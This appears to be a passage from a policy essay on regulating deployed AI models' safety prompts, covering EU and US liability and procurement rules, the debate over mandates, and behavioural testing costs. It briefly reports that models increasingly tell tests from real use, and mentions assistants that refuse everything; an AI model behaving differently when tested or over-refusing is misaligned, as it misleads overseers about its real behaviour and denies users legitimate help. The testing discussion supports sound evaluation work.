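People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The operator therefore bears more of the harm, even when the harm is hard to value. The law excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the shop's assistant.

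Public buyers can set conditions without regulating the whole market. Under the AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply, public authorities may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's database but isn't. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order on political neutrality in federal AI purchases lets vendors show their models' ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. An agency could ask for the same documents to check safety rules, which the order doesn't cover. A large contract would be worth far more to most vendors than the money they could save on tokens by cutting those rules.

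| Rule | Starts | What it requires | How a deployer could comply with fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Products launched after December 8, 2026 | An outcome: the safety people are entitled to expect | Enforce rules in software or training |
| EU AI Act, high-risk deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 | A process | Shorten any text the instructions for use don't require |
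| EU AI Act, sexual images | December 2, 2026 | An outcome, with adequate safeguards | Use filters or refusal training |
| EU AI Act, notice that a chatbot is AI | August 2, 2026 | Information for users, in no fixed wording | Display a notice in the app |
| California, companion chatbots | January 1, 2026 | A process, plus notices to users | Use timers and a guard classifier |
| US federal purchases | Order issued in July 2025 | Disclosure | Disclose a short prompt, or evaluations instead |

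None of these rules sets a minimum prompt length. A deployer that shortened its safety text for good reasons would face little risk under them if it could show that the protection still worked.

### The dispute over mandates

European politicians disagree about whether existing law is enough. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a debate in October over whether to bring them back. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, just as the maker of an exploding phone charger would.

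Arba Kokalari, a centre-right politician who led the European Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, and parts of it aren't yet in force. Business leaders at a meeting in March warned that differences between national laws could increase litigation, according to *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The European Justice Forum, a business group, wants the Commission to clarify when courts should presume that a product is defective.

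The case against mandates is strongest when compliance has a high fixed cost. If compliance costs $10,000 a year, the shop pays about 0.03 cents per call, while a deployer with 100 calls a day pays 27 cents. The small deployer might drop its assistant or buy one from a large company that can spread the cost. Exempting small deployers would avoid this, but their customers would lose the protection.

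Mandates can also reward longer policies rather than safer systems. If a court or regulator accepted a long written policy as proof of care, the shop could double the length of its specification with boilerplate for another $960 a month on Opus with prompt caching. The extra text might make the model follow the useful rules less reliably. Economists also disagree about whether a weak minimum standard could lead model providers to do less safety work.

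The case for mandates is strongest where the victim has no bargaining power. Cheaper tokens and free wording would make the address rule easier to keep, but they wouldn't make the shop pay if the rule were missing. Contracts protect the companies that sign them, and voluntary certificates attract companies already willing to be checked. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most AI risk management initiatives remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into law.

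The new product liability directive meets part of van Sparrentak's demand by covering physical injuries. It excludes most financial losses and does not cover harm during testing, which she also wants a new law to address. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist politician Brando Benifei discuss another gap, which is how to assign responsibility among the many companies involved in one AI product. For the shop's address rule, clearer liability for the disclosure itself would probably do more than a new paperwork duty, because the cost of liability would fall mainly on deployers whose assistants fail.

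### Rules about text and tests of behaviour

A regulator could require a minimum amount of safety text to stop deployers from cutting safety rules, but length is a poor measure of protection. The requirement would be easy to check, and deployers would know exactly what to do. However, a 2,000-token minimum would penalise a shop that had moved its refund limit into software, while a page of vague warnings would pass. Token counts for the same text also vary between models, so the results would be inconsistent.

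A length rule would also miss the failures that are hardest for outsiders to see. The system prompt could stay at the required length even if a summary left out a customer's warning or a cheaper model failed to follow half the rules.

Requiring particular text makes more sense when the text itself protects the user. A crisis line's phone number, for example, has to be exactly right. Even then, the law should require that the user sees the number and let the deployer decide whether the model or the app displays it.

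A behavioural test would check whether the assistant still follows its rules under realistic conditions. For each important rule, the deployer would write varied conversations in which someone tries to get the assistant to break it. The deployer would run them with the full history and again after the software has summarised a long session, and would repeat the test whenever the model changed. The test should also include permitted requests, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score.

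The 59-case test of the address rule described earlier costs about $10 on Opus for short conversations. Testing after summarisation costs more because each session has to become long first. Running an agent until its history reaches 150,000 tokens costs about $3.20 with caching, so 59 such sessions would cost about $190. A shop whose conversations never get that long wouldn't need to test after summarisation.

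Passing 59 cases shows only that the failure rate is probably below 5%, and a rate near 5% is too high for a rule that protects someone's life. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Running that many short conversations would cost about $530, but writing 3,000 varied cases would cost much more.

Companies could also tune their products to pass a known test, so the regulator would need to keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the results could overstate how well the models behave outside tests. Records of real failures would be a useful check on those results.

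The cost of testing is a serious objection for small deployers. If each of twenty rules needed both tests, testing would cost about $4,000 per model change, not counting staff time. A deployer with 100 calls a day spends only $292 a year on its safety text at full price.

The company that makes the agent software could do much of that testing once for all its customers. Whether a summary keeps a rule depends heavily on the summariser and its instructions, which thousands of deployers may share. A regulator or large buyer could ask the company to show that summaries keep rules under the default settings and with each supported model. Small deployers would then need to test only the rules specific to their business.
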